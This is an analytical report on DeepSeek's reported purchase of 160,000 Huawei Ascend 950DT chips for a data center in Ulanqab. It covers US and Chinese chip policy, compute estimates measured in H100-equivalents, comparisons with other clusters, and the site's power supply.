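DeepSeek plans to lease computing capacity in Ulanqab as well as build its own there, 凤凰网科技 reported. Leasing could give DeepSeek working server halls before its own are ready, and the landlord would be left with the building if demand is lower than expected. DeepSeek should have many landlords to choose from, since five data center companies signed agreements in late August for computing centers in the city with a combined planned capacity of 6.3 gigawatts, according to 快科技. It is unclear whether DeepSeek would rent empty halls for its own Huawei chips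 or halls already filled with someone else's chips. In the second case, part of its Ulanqab capacity might not run on Ascend chips.

The company is also working on a chip that could eventually replace some of Huawei's. Three people described the project to Reuters in July (*Exclusive-China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*, 2026). The chip is for inference, which is also how DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the 950DTs. DeepSeek started the project about a year earlier and has talked to chip designers, memory makers and foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. It has recruited chip engineers without advertising the jobs publicly. Reuters said the project was at an early stage, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

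Many large AI companies want a chip of their own. In June, OpenAI presented its first inference chip, developed with Broadcom. For a company that runs a few models at large scale, a chip built for those models can cost less and use less power than a general-purpose one. Developing a chip also improves the company's bargaining position with its suppliers, even before the chip exists.

For DeepSeek, though, designing a chip would not solve the shortage. US rules keep Chinese designers out of the most advanced foreign foundries, so DeepSeek would probably have to compete with Huawei for Chinese factory space and scarce memory. A competitive chip also usually takes years to develop, so it is unlikely to replace the 950DTs in the first part of the data center. The chip project is evidence that DeepSeek, which is buying from Huawei now, would like to depend on it less later, but it is weaker evidence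 that DeepSeek will be able to.

### Pressure from Beijing and from Washington

The main objection to this view is that Chinese AI companies do not choose their chips freely. Reuters noted in its report on DeepSeek's chip that Beijing has been pressing leading technology companies to build domestic alternatives to Nvidia, and DeepSeek is China's best-known AI developer. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, plans a one-gigawatt project that will use only domestic chips, according to 凤凰网科技. If several companies choose domestic chips at the same time, government pressure may be the reason.

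The state also owns part of DeepSeek. In the June round, the national AI investment fund was the only investor allowed to buy shares in the company directly, and the only one besides Liang with voting rights. The state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom invested in the second round.

These stakes are weak evidence of state control. 敖 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* that the national fund put in 1 billion yuan and held about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek in July. The partnership structure left Liang in control. China Mobile contributed less than 8 percent of the second round. However, Beijing can influence a Chinese company without owning shares, so its small holdings don't rule out state pressure.

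A better reply is that political pressure can explain why DeepSeek would buy from Huawei, but not why it would buy so much. A company that only wanted to please the government could place a modest order and announce it, whereas DeepSeek has reportedly planned a very large one and said nothing in public. It has paying customers and rising sales, and it rations its service, so it would need more chips whoever made them. Its own chip project doesn't settle the matter, since Beijing wants a Chinese alternative to Nvidia whether Huawei or DeepSeek designs it. Most likely, business needs determined the size of the order and politics narrowed the choice of supplier.

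The claim that the order reveals little about the export controls is harder to defend. The controls are meant to make Chinese companies short of computing power, and DeepSeek says it is short. Liang called the controls a challenge for the company in a 2024 interview. But American companies are short of computing power too. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited usage to cope with demand, and neither faces any restriction on buying Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's shortage alone therefore doesn't show that the controls are working.

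How long the shortage lasts could be more informative. At the end of July, OpenAI announced price cuts of up to 80 percent on some of its GPT-5.6 models, 财新网 reported, and two weeks later DeepSeek multiplied its own prices. The two companies may have had different commercial plans, and DeepSeek had been charging far less to begin with. But if American companies keep adding capacity and cutting prices while DeepSeek waits for Huawei, the wait will become hard to describe as an ordinary business problem.

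## Whether DeepSeek could buy Nvidia chips instead

DeepSeek almost certainly had no legal way to buy 160,000 Nvidia chips for Ulanqab in September 2026. The US does not license Nvidia's newest chips for China, and China was letting in only small numbers of the H200, the best Nvidia chip the US licenses for sale there. DeepSeek therefore had little choice but to buy Chinese chips on this scale, though neither government is known to have required it to buy them from Huawei.

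### Which chips the US allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length allows a fair comparison, since chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with its memory each second.

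The current limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Officials review license applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips above either limit face a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will normally refuse a license. The table applies the limits to three chips, using their makers' published specifications.

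| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did under earlier rules.

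To get a license, the seller must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Sales of a chip model in China, measured in total processing performance (TPP), may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial. H200s therefore travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, which charges a 25 percent tariff on them, before going to China.

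If a cloud company buys H200s and rents them out, its customers need the Bureau's approval to share the parameters of models trained on those chips with anyone the license does not name. Read literally, this condition would stop DeepSeek from offering a model trained on H200s rented in China for free download, as it usually does with its models, without that approval. The condition does not appear to cover chips that DeepSeek buys for its own use.

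DeepSeek can't avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary abroad. The license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explained in June, and license applications for such purchases face a presumption of denial. A separate rule from November 2026 restricts remote use of American chips in other countries.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

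The US first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, with limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips that blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the basis of the model that made it famous. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test (Federal Register, 2023), so the H800 needed a license too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did arithmetic slowly but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference.

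The Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that it let sales resume three months later. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had asked for the evidence behind the decision. He warned that China might get millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities" (Moolenaar, 2025).

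By May 2026, Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee put Tencent's share at 150,000 chips, Alibaba's at 75,000, Baidu's at 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's at 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies, so being on that list does not automatically prevent a license. Together they account for less than a third of the approved chips, and DeepSeek may or may not be among the other buyers.

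Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But a license permits a sale without guaranteeing it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the committee's records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped".

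### How Beijing limits Nvidia purchases

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips almost as soon as the US let H20 sales resume. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments more strictly at major ports.

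In November 2025, Reuters reported a broader rule requiring new data centers with state funding to use domestic AI chips. Those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. It is unclear whether the rule affects DeepSeek, a private company that has not said whether the Ulanqab project will receive public money. Even without public money, DeepSeek could come under the rule by leasing space in a state-funded data center. Officials gave most of these instructions privately, so outsiders don't know exactly what they cover.

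The US decision to allow H200 sales therefore had little effect at first, and in April 2026 the two governments still disagreed about the conditions, according to The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

Beijing relaxed its position in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told several companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. The government had not settled on a total, but it might be less than 200,000 for all companies together. An order as large as DeepSeek's reported purchase of 160,000 Huawei chips would use more than 80 percent of such a quota.

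DeepSeek would also have had trouble justifying a large request. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. If so, officials had reason to favor companies that needed H200s for training. DeepSeek reportedly wants the Ulanqab chips for inference, which Chinese chips handle more easily than training.

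Few H200s arrived even after July. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong may have offered a way to satisfy both governments, because US export rules treat it as part of China while Beijing treats it as separate from the mainland for customs.

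About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. This is the best evidence that Beijing, not Washington, had become the main obstacle to buying H200s.

On November 17 Colette Kress, who was briefly running Nvidia after Jensen Huang's resignation, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200 and H20, to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $27,000 each, that would be about 90,000 chips for the whole country,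 a little over half the number DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy from Huawei. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but no report names DeepSeek as one of them.

As of early December 2026, US rules still allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to licensed Chinese buyers, but Nvidia has no plans to ship any.

### US guidance on using Ascend chips

Washington has also tried to discourage companies from using Huawei's chips. US export rules can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used American software or equipment. In May 2025 the Bureau said it presumed this was true of three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and that their production had probably broken US rules. Under General Prohibition 10, anyone who knowingly buys or uses such a chip may also be breaking the rules. The Bureau first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated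 US export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them.

China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measures might be violating Chinese law. A company in China that refused Ascend chips because of the US guidance could therefore face legal trouble there.

The guidance predates the 950DT, but the same reasoning would apply if SMIC makes the processor with American equipment. The US can't stop DeepSeek from running Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. It could put DeepSeek on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need a license for American technology, and DeepSeek would then lose access to the case-by-case policy for H200s. This looks unlikely over Ascend purchases alone, since Washington has approved H200 sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which both approached Huawei about Ascend 950 chips in April.

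### The allegation that DeepSeek used banned chips

DeepSeek may also have obtained Nvidia chips illegally. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China through other countries. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized the report. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip. DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly.

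In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the US knew this or how DeepSeek had acquired them. The official's statement makes the allegation more credible, since a government can have evidence that reporters lack. But it is not an official finding, and as far as is publicly known, no US agency has published evidence for the allegation or charged DeepSeek.

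Even if the allegation is true, DeepSeek could not realistically fill the Ulanqab cluster with smuggled chips. Smugglers would have to move a very large number of them without attracting attention, and Nvidia would not support or repair them. Smuggling routes are also becoming riskier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the US rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, because buyers there might pass them on. The allegation matters more as evidence of what DeepSeek wants, since a company that broke the law to train on Blackwell chips would presumably buy them if it could.

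### How much choice DeepSeek had

The two governments had removed Huawei's strongest competitor, Nvidia, so DeepSeek's main alternative in September 2026 was another Chinese chipmaker. DeepSeek also had ordinary commercial reasons to prefer Huawei. It had already spent months adapting V4 to Huawei's chips. The Manila Times reported in April that the Ascend 950 series was the only Chinese chip line to support a more compressed number format, which lets a chip do more calculations a second at lower cost. Huawei was also planning to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, so it could at least consider an order of this size.

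DeepSeek might not have chosen the H200 even if Beijing had allowed it. The Manila Times described the H200 as better than the 950PR, and DeepSeek could in principle have had H200s well before Huawei finished delivering the 950DT. But the H200 dates from before late 2024, and the first part of the Ulanqab site will open in late 2027 at the earliest. By then, DeepSeek might reasonably want newer chips, even from a weaker supplier. Blackwell chips would be much more attractive, but the US ban clearly limits DeepSeek's access to them.

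If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong and DeepSeek cut its Huawei order and bought them, that would be strong evidence that DeepSeek had turned to Huawei for lack of an alternative. If DeepSeek kept the order, the reason could be the H200's age or a real preference for Ascend.

Washington could better test why DeepSeek buys Chinese chips by allowing Blackwell sales. If Beijing kept those chips out too, Chinese policy would be enough to explain DeepSeek's choice. If Beijing let them in, DeepSeek would for the first time be choosing between Huawei's best chip and a far stronger one from Nvidia. Congress is more inclined to tighten the rules. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict AI chip exports to China, Roll Call (2026) reported. Tighter rules would provide little evidence of what DeepSeek prefers, because Nvidia is already shipping nothing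 to China under the present ones.

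## How much computing 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips would provide

If DeepSeek uses the fastest version of the Ascend 950DT, its 160,000 chips would do arithmetic about as fast as 80,000 to 88,000 Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. They would read from memory about as fast as 190,000 H100s, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed for running models. The cluster would be one of Huawei's largest but far smaller than the biggest American ones.

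### The chip and its versions

Huawei makes the 950DT and another chip, the 950PR, from the same silicon but gives them different memory because the two stages of answering a request with a language model use memory differently. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip reads from memory constantly. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) presented the 950PR as the chip for prefill and the 950DT as the chip for decode and training.

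The FP4, FP8 and BF16 formats store each number in 4, 8 and 16 bits. Shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. The top version of the 950DT reaches 2,007 teraFLOPS (trillion operations a second) in FP4, 1,034 in FP8 and 547 in BF16. It has 144 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes a second. These figures come from Lockwood's online notes, which reproduce data from Huawei's technical white paper.

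The 950DT is slower in BF16 than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei advertised 300,000 teraFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about 780 per chip. That figure is presumably for a 16-bit format, because the 910C has no circuits for FP8. Epoch AI notes that Huawei reduced the processor silicon from two pieces of about 665 square millimeters each to two of about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain flaws. The 950DT compensates for its lower BF16 speed by supporting FP8 and FP4.

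Huawei lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores and with 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Chipmakers commonly switch off a chip's faulty cores and sell it as a slower version instead of throwing it away. All versions have the same memory speed.

None of the reports specifies which version DeepSeek would get, but the products on sale suggest that it may not be the best one. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD lists cabinets of 64 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of memory, and a cabinet's speed divided by 64 matches that of the 32-core version. The Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, also has 96 gigabytes per chip, but its listed speeds match the 28-core version. Epoch AI likewise assumes 96 gigabytes for the 950DTs that ship in 2026. DeepSeek might still get the 144-gigabyte version, since it is an important customer and most of its chips would arrive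 in 2027, when Huawei may have more memory available.

### The totals for 160,000 chips

In FP8, 160,000 chips at 1,034 teraFLOPS each would provide about 165 million teraFLOPS, or 165 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. At 144 gigabytes per chip, the cluster would have about 23 petabytes of memory. The table gives the same calculation for three versions.

| Total for 160,000 chips | 36 cores, 144 GB | 32 cores, 96 GB | 28 cores, 96 GB |
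|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (exaFLOPS) | 321 | 285 | 250 |
| FP8 (exaFLOPS) | 165 | 147 | 129 |
| BF16 (exaFLOPS) | 88 | 78 | 68 |
| Memory (petabytes) | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes a second) | 640 | 640 | 640 |

The weakest version of the chip is 22 percent slower at arithmetic than the strongest and has a third less memory. The difference in memory could matter more to DeepSeek. The 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each, so a copy would need at least 12 chips with 144 gigabytes of memory or 17 chips with 96. The whole cluster could hold at most about 13,300 copies with the larger memory or 9,400 with the smaller. The real numbers would be lower because each group of chips also needs memory for its users' conversations.

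### Converting the totals to H100s

Analysts often express a mixed collection of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. They divide one chip's speed by the H100's and multiply the result by the number of chips. An H100 reaches 989 teraFLOPS in BF16 and has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, according to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing with AI chips. A top 950DT reaches 547 teraFLOPS in BF16, or 0.55 of an H100, so 160,000 of them would match about 88,000 H100s at that precision. Each 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, or 1.19 times an H100's, so the cluster would match about 191,000 H100s in memory bandwidth.

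| H100-equivalents of 160,000 chips, by | 36 cores, 144 GB | 28 cores, 96 GB |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed | 88,000 | 69,000 |
| FP8 speed | 84,000 | 65,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 191,000 | 191,000 |
| Memory capacity | 288,000 | 192,000 |

Even the lower rows slightly overstate the cluster's computing power relative to H100s. Ascend chips have Cube cores for matrix calculations, which make up most of a language model's work, and Vector cores for other operations. Lockwood notes that Huawei's published speeds for the 950PR add the two together, whereas the H100 figures above include only Nvidia's matrix circuits. The 950DT's speeds fit the same pattern. Cube cores are twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but the chip's total rises by only 487 teraFLOPS, from 547 to 1,034. The Cube cores must therefore supply 487 teraFLOPS in BF16, and the Vector cores the remaining 60. Based on the Cube cores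 alone, the cluster would equal about 79,000 H100s in both BF16 and FP8, or 61,000 with the weakest chips.

The 950DT compares better with the H100 in FP4, because the H100 has no FP4 circuits and can process 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. A 950DT at 2,007 teraFLOPS would roughly match an H100 at 1,979. If DeepSeek could do all its arithmetic in FP4 without making the model's answers worse, the cluster would provide as much computing as about 162,000 H100s. Models usually need more precision for some steps, so the true figure would be lower.

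### Why memory bandwidth matters when a model writes

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each would fit on a single chip of either kind. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to write each token, so a single user would get up to 57 tokens a second from Huawei's 950DT and 48 from Nvidia's H100. The H100's faster arithmetic doesn't help here, because each parameter requires only one multiplication and one addition. A 950DT could do about 260 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

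Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user's answer. With about 130 users, the 950DT's arithmetic takes as long as its reading. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 users. The 950DT is therefore 19 percent faster than the H100 with up to about 130 users, but only about half as fast with 300 or more.

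Bandwidth matters more for real models than in this example. The chip also has to read the stored record of each conversation, and each reading serves only one user. Long conversations therefore keep the memory busy even when the chip serves many people. DeepSeek's large models also contain many separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each expert's parameters serve only a fraction of the users, so the chip needs many more users to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

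In prefill, by contrast, the chip has all the prompt's tokens at once and can apply each parameter to thousands of them, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. The number of H100s that best represents the cluster therefore depends on how DeepSeek uses it. If DeepSeek uses cheaper 950PRs for prefill and keeps the 950DTs for decode, as Huawei intends, 190,000 H100s is the fairer comparison. If the 950DTs do both jobs, the figure is between 80,000 and 190,000, and closer to 80,000 for customers who send long documents and want short replies.

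### Peak speed and usable speed

These figures are peaks, which a chip reaches only if data always arrives in time. In large training runs it often doesn't, because the chips have to stop and exchange results. Huawei said at its annual conference in September 2026 that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in clusters of conventional servers, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Huawei executive Yang Chaobin said that the company's own way of connecting chips lets a 100,000-chip cluster use 35 percent of its peak arithmetic speed, up from 20 percent, according to 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (2026). At those rates, a peak of 88 exaFLOPS in BF16 would give about 18 or 31 exaFLOPS of useful work.

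These percentages come from Huawei, which sells the chips. An increase from 20 to 35 percent is a factor of 1.75, but 财经网 reported a factor of 2.75 from the same conference. Huawei got the higher factor from a simulation, which may have covered different systems. Neither figure is reliable enough for planning a data center.

For inference, software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis on one of Nvidia's current systems. With each user receiving about 35 tokens a second, each chip produced a total of 1,920 tokens a second using one program for running models and 9,228 using another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI thinks Ascend chips probably achieve less in practice than their H100-equivalents suggest. Measurements on DeepSeek's own models are a better guide to the size of the shortfall.

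### How the chips connect

An Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects its 8,192 chips in layers, with 64 chips in each cabinet, 16 cabinets in each group, and eight groups in the full system. Optical cables link the cabinets. The full system has 128 cabinets of chips and 32 of communications equipment, and covers about 1,000 square meters. Xu gave its speed as 8 exaFLOPS in FP8 and its memory as 1,152 terabytes, or 144 gigabytes a chip.

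Each chip can send about one terabyte a second into this network and receive as much. Epoch AI points out that the network cannot guarantee this rate between every pair of chips. Neighboring chips in the same cabinet have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that other traffic may be using. A large SuperPoD therefore works well only if the software keeps most communication between nearby chips. Nvidia builds smaller groups of 72 chips in a rack, all of which can exchange data at 0.9 terabytes a second at the same time. Outside the rack, the speed falls to a ninth of that.

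DeepSeek may also not receive the 8,192-chip system. Huawei's product page offers the SuperPoD with 64 or 1,024 chips and calls the 1,024-chip version the largest. Huawei showed that version at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026* (2026). *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) describes a row of 20 cabinets there. Sixteen held the chips, and the other four were presumably for communications. 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) still gave 8,192 chips as the maximum. DeepSeek's order would fill about 20 systems of 8,192 chips or 156 systems of 1,024.

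The choice makes little difference for inference. A system of 1,024 chips with 96 gigabytes each has room for about 60 copies of V4-Pro at one byte per parameter. Linking many chips is still useful because DeepSeek can spread a model's experts among them, so each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory free for conversations. But this benefit comes from the connections within a system. Separate systems can serve different customers, and a fault in one does not stop the others.

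Slow deliveries and leased space could leave the chips spread over several buildings. DeepSeek would need to connect all the chips only if it wanted to train one very large model on the whole cluster.

### Huawei's other clusters

Huawei advertises a bigger machine, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would combine 64 full-size SuperPoDs, or 524,288 chips, and reach 524 exaFLOPS in FP8. DeepSeek's cluster would have a little under a third as many chips. Tom's Hardware estimated in *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) that the SuperCluster's equipment alone would cover 64,000 square meters, about nine soccer fields, and doubted that many companies could house it.

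Huawei is offering the SuperCluster for sale, but a complete one probably doesn't exist yet. In July 2026 the market research firm TrendForce described its maximum size, writing that it "can scale to 500,000 accelerators". Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026, too few for one full SuperCluster.

Most Huawei systems in use are far smaller than DeepSeek's would be. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend SuperPoDs for over 370 customers by September 2026, according to *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026). Most or all of these were older systems with up to 384 910C chips each, so the average customer had fewer than three systems, or roughly 1,000 chips. A thousand of the older systems at full size would provide about 300 exaFLOPS in a 16-bit format. DeepSeek's order would provide 23 to 29 percent of that, depending on the chip version.

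The only known single site of comparable size is Huawei's at Horinger, which Epoch AI estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents. By the FP8 method that Epoch AI uses for newer Ascend chips, DeepSeek's cluster would provide 84,000 H100-equivalents with the top version of the 950DT and 65,000 with the weakest, so it would be about as large as Horinger is now or somewhat smaller. It would probably have more chips, since Horinger would need about 100,000 to reach Epoch AI's estimate if they were all 910Cs.

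The comparison with Horinger supports the phrase "one of the largest known". Larger clusters may exist without being publicly known, because Chinese companies rarely publish the size of their clusters. ByteDance, for example, has reportedly ordered 350,000 Ascend 950 chips and could put a large share of them in one place without announcing it.

Outside Huawei, the main Chinese rival is the Dawning 8000 from the computer maker Sugon. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called it the country's first domestically produced AI cluster with 100,000 accelerators. It debuted publicly at the same Shanghai conference. DeepSeek's cluster would have more chips, but it is impossible to tell which would provide more computing without knowing how fast Sugon's chips are.

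### The largest American clusters

Xu praised the SuperCluster in September 2025 by saying it would have 2.5 times as many chips as Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, and 1.3 times as much computing power. That implies Colossus had about 400 exaFLOPS in FP8. By Huawei's reckoning, DeepSeek's cluster would have about 40 percent of the computing power xAI already had more than two years before the Ulanqab site opens.

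Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, has grown a great deal since. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that it would soon have nearly 1.44 million GPUs in operation. That total is for the whole company, which may spread the GPUs over several sites. Even if each GPU were only as fast as an H100, the company would have about 16 times the BF16 speed of DeepSeek's 160,000 chips and 7.5 times their memory bandwidth.

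A closer comparison is a cloud system that Oracle introduced in 2024, with up to 131,072 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Tom's Hardware gives its peak as 2,400 exaFLOPS in FP4, against 321 for DeepSeek's cluster. That comparison is probably unfair to Huawei. Oracle's total is about 18,000 teraFLOPS a chip, whereas *FP8 is All You Need* lists 7,000 for ordinary FP4 calculations on a B200. Oracle was probably counting the speedup from skipping zeros, which many models cannot fully use. In ordinary FP8 calculations, Oracle's system would reach about 590 exaFLOPS, or 3.6 times DeepSeek's total. Its memory bandwidth would be only about 1.6 times that of DeepSeek's cluster.

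### What the cluster will be worth when the site opens

DeepSeek reportedly wants the first part of the site running in late 2027 or early 2028, and its American competitors will be using newer chips by then. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that racks with Nvidia's new Rubin chips were already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A Rubin chip reaches 17,500 teraFLOPS in FP8 and has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. About 9,500 Rubin chips, or about 130 racks, would match the FP8 performance of all 160,000 of DeepSeek's chips. Matching their memory bandwidth would take about 29,000 Rubin chips, or 400 racks.

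Huawei said in September that a newer chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. It would deliver 2,000 teraFLOPS in FP8, nearly twice as many as the 950DT, so about 83,000 of the newer chips would match the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's whole order. Huawei plans to sell air-cooled systems of these chips from the second quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones from the third. Deliveries of the 950DT may run through 2027, so DeepSeek could have a reason to switch part of its order to the 960DT if Huawei can make enough of them.

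## Whether the site and its power supply can carry the cluster

Power supply is unlikely to delay DeepSeek's 160,000-chip cluster. With their servers, network and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 300 to 340 megawatts, about a third of the gigawatt planned for the site. Another campus in Ulanqab probably runs a similar number of Huawei chips already. Supply for the rest of the gigawatt is less certain, because companies have signed contracts in the city for far more power than its data centers now use, and a new grid connection can take longer to build than a data center.

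### Cheap power, cold air and a short train ride

Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.35 to 0.38 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, 快科技 reported, and Zhang found a lower price, 0.32 yuan, at a data center there run by the cloud company UCloud. Most of eastern China pays more than 0.6 yuan, according to the DeepSeek column on Huxiu (虎嗅网).

The city's average temperature is 4.3 degrees Celsius, so operators can cool their servers with outside air for about ten months a year. The industry measures the benefit by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data center uses divided by the electricity its computers use. According to The Energy Mag, China's state planners want data centers in Inner Mongolia to keep their PUE below 1.2, so cooling and other overheads must add less than 20 percent to the electricity the computers use. The video company Kuaishou reports a PUE of 1.08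 to 1.15 for its center in Ulanqab.

The fastest trains from Beijing reach the city in about 100 minutes, and data takes 2.1 milliseconds, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing* (2026). The Huxiu columnist thinks the train matters more because a campus of this size has faults to fix every day during construction, and DeepSeek's Beijing engineers can travel there and back in a day.

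The short cable to Beijing still helps with inference. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes Chinese companies moving training west for cheap energy while keeping inference in the east, near their users. Ulanqab is close enough to Beijing to handle inference too. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so a round trip to Beijing of about 4 milliseconds makes little difference.

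### The state program and a rival explanation

Ulanqab belongs to one of the eight hubs of "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program the Chinese government launched in 2022 to steer data centers from the crowded east to western regions with spare land and energy. New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*.

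The state-run Global Times wrote in August that Ulanqab's growth highlighted China's "institutional strengths". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told the paper that the government had drawn up a plan and built the backbone of a national computing network, and that private companies had then invested their own money.

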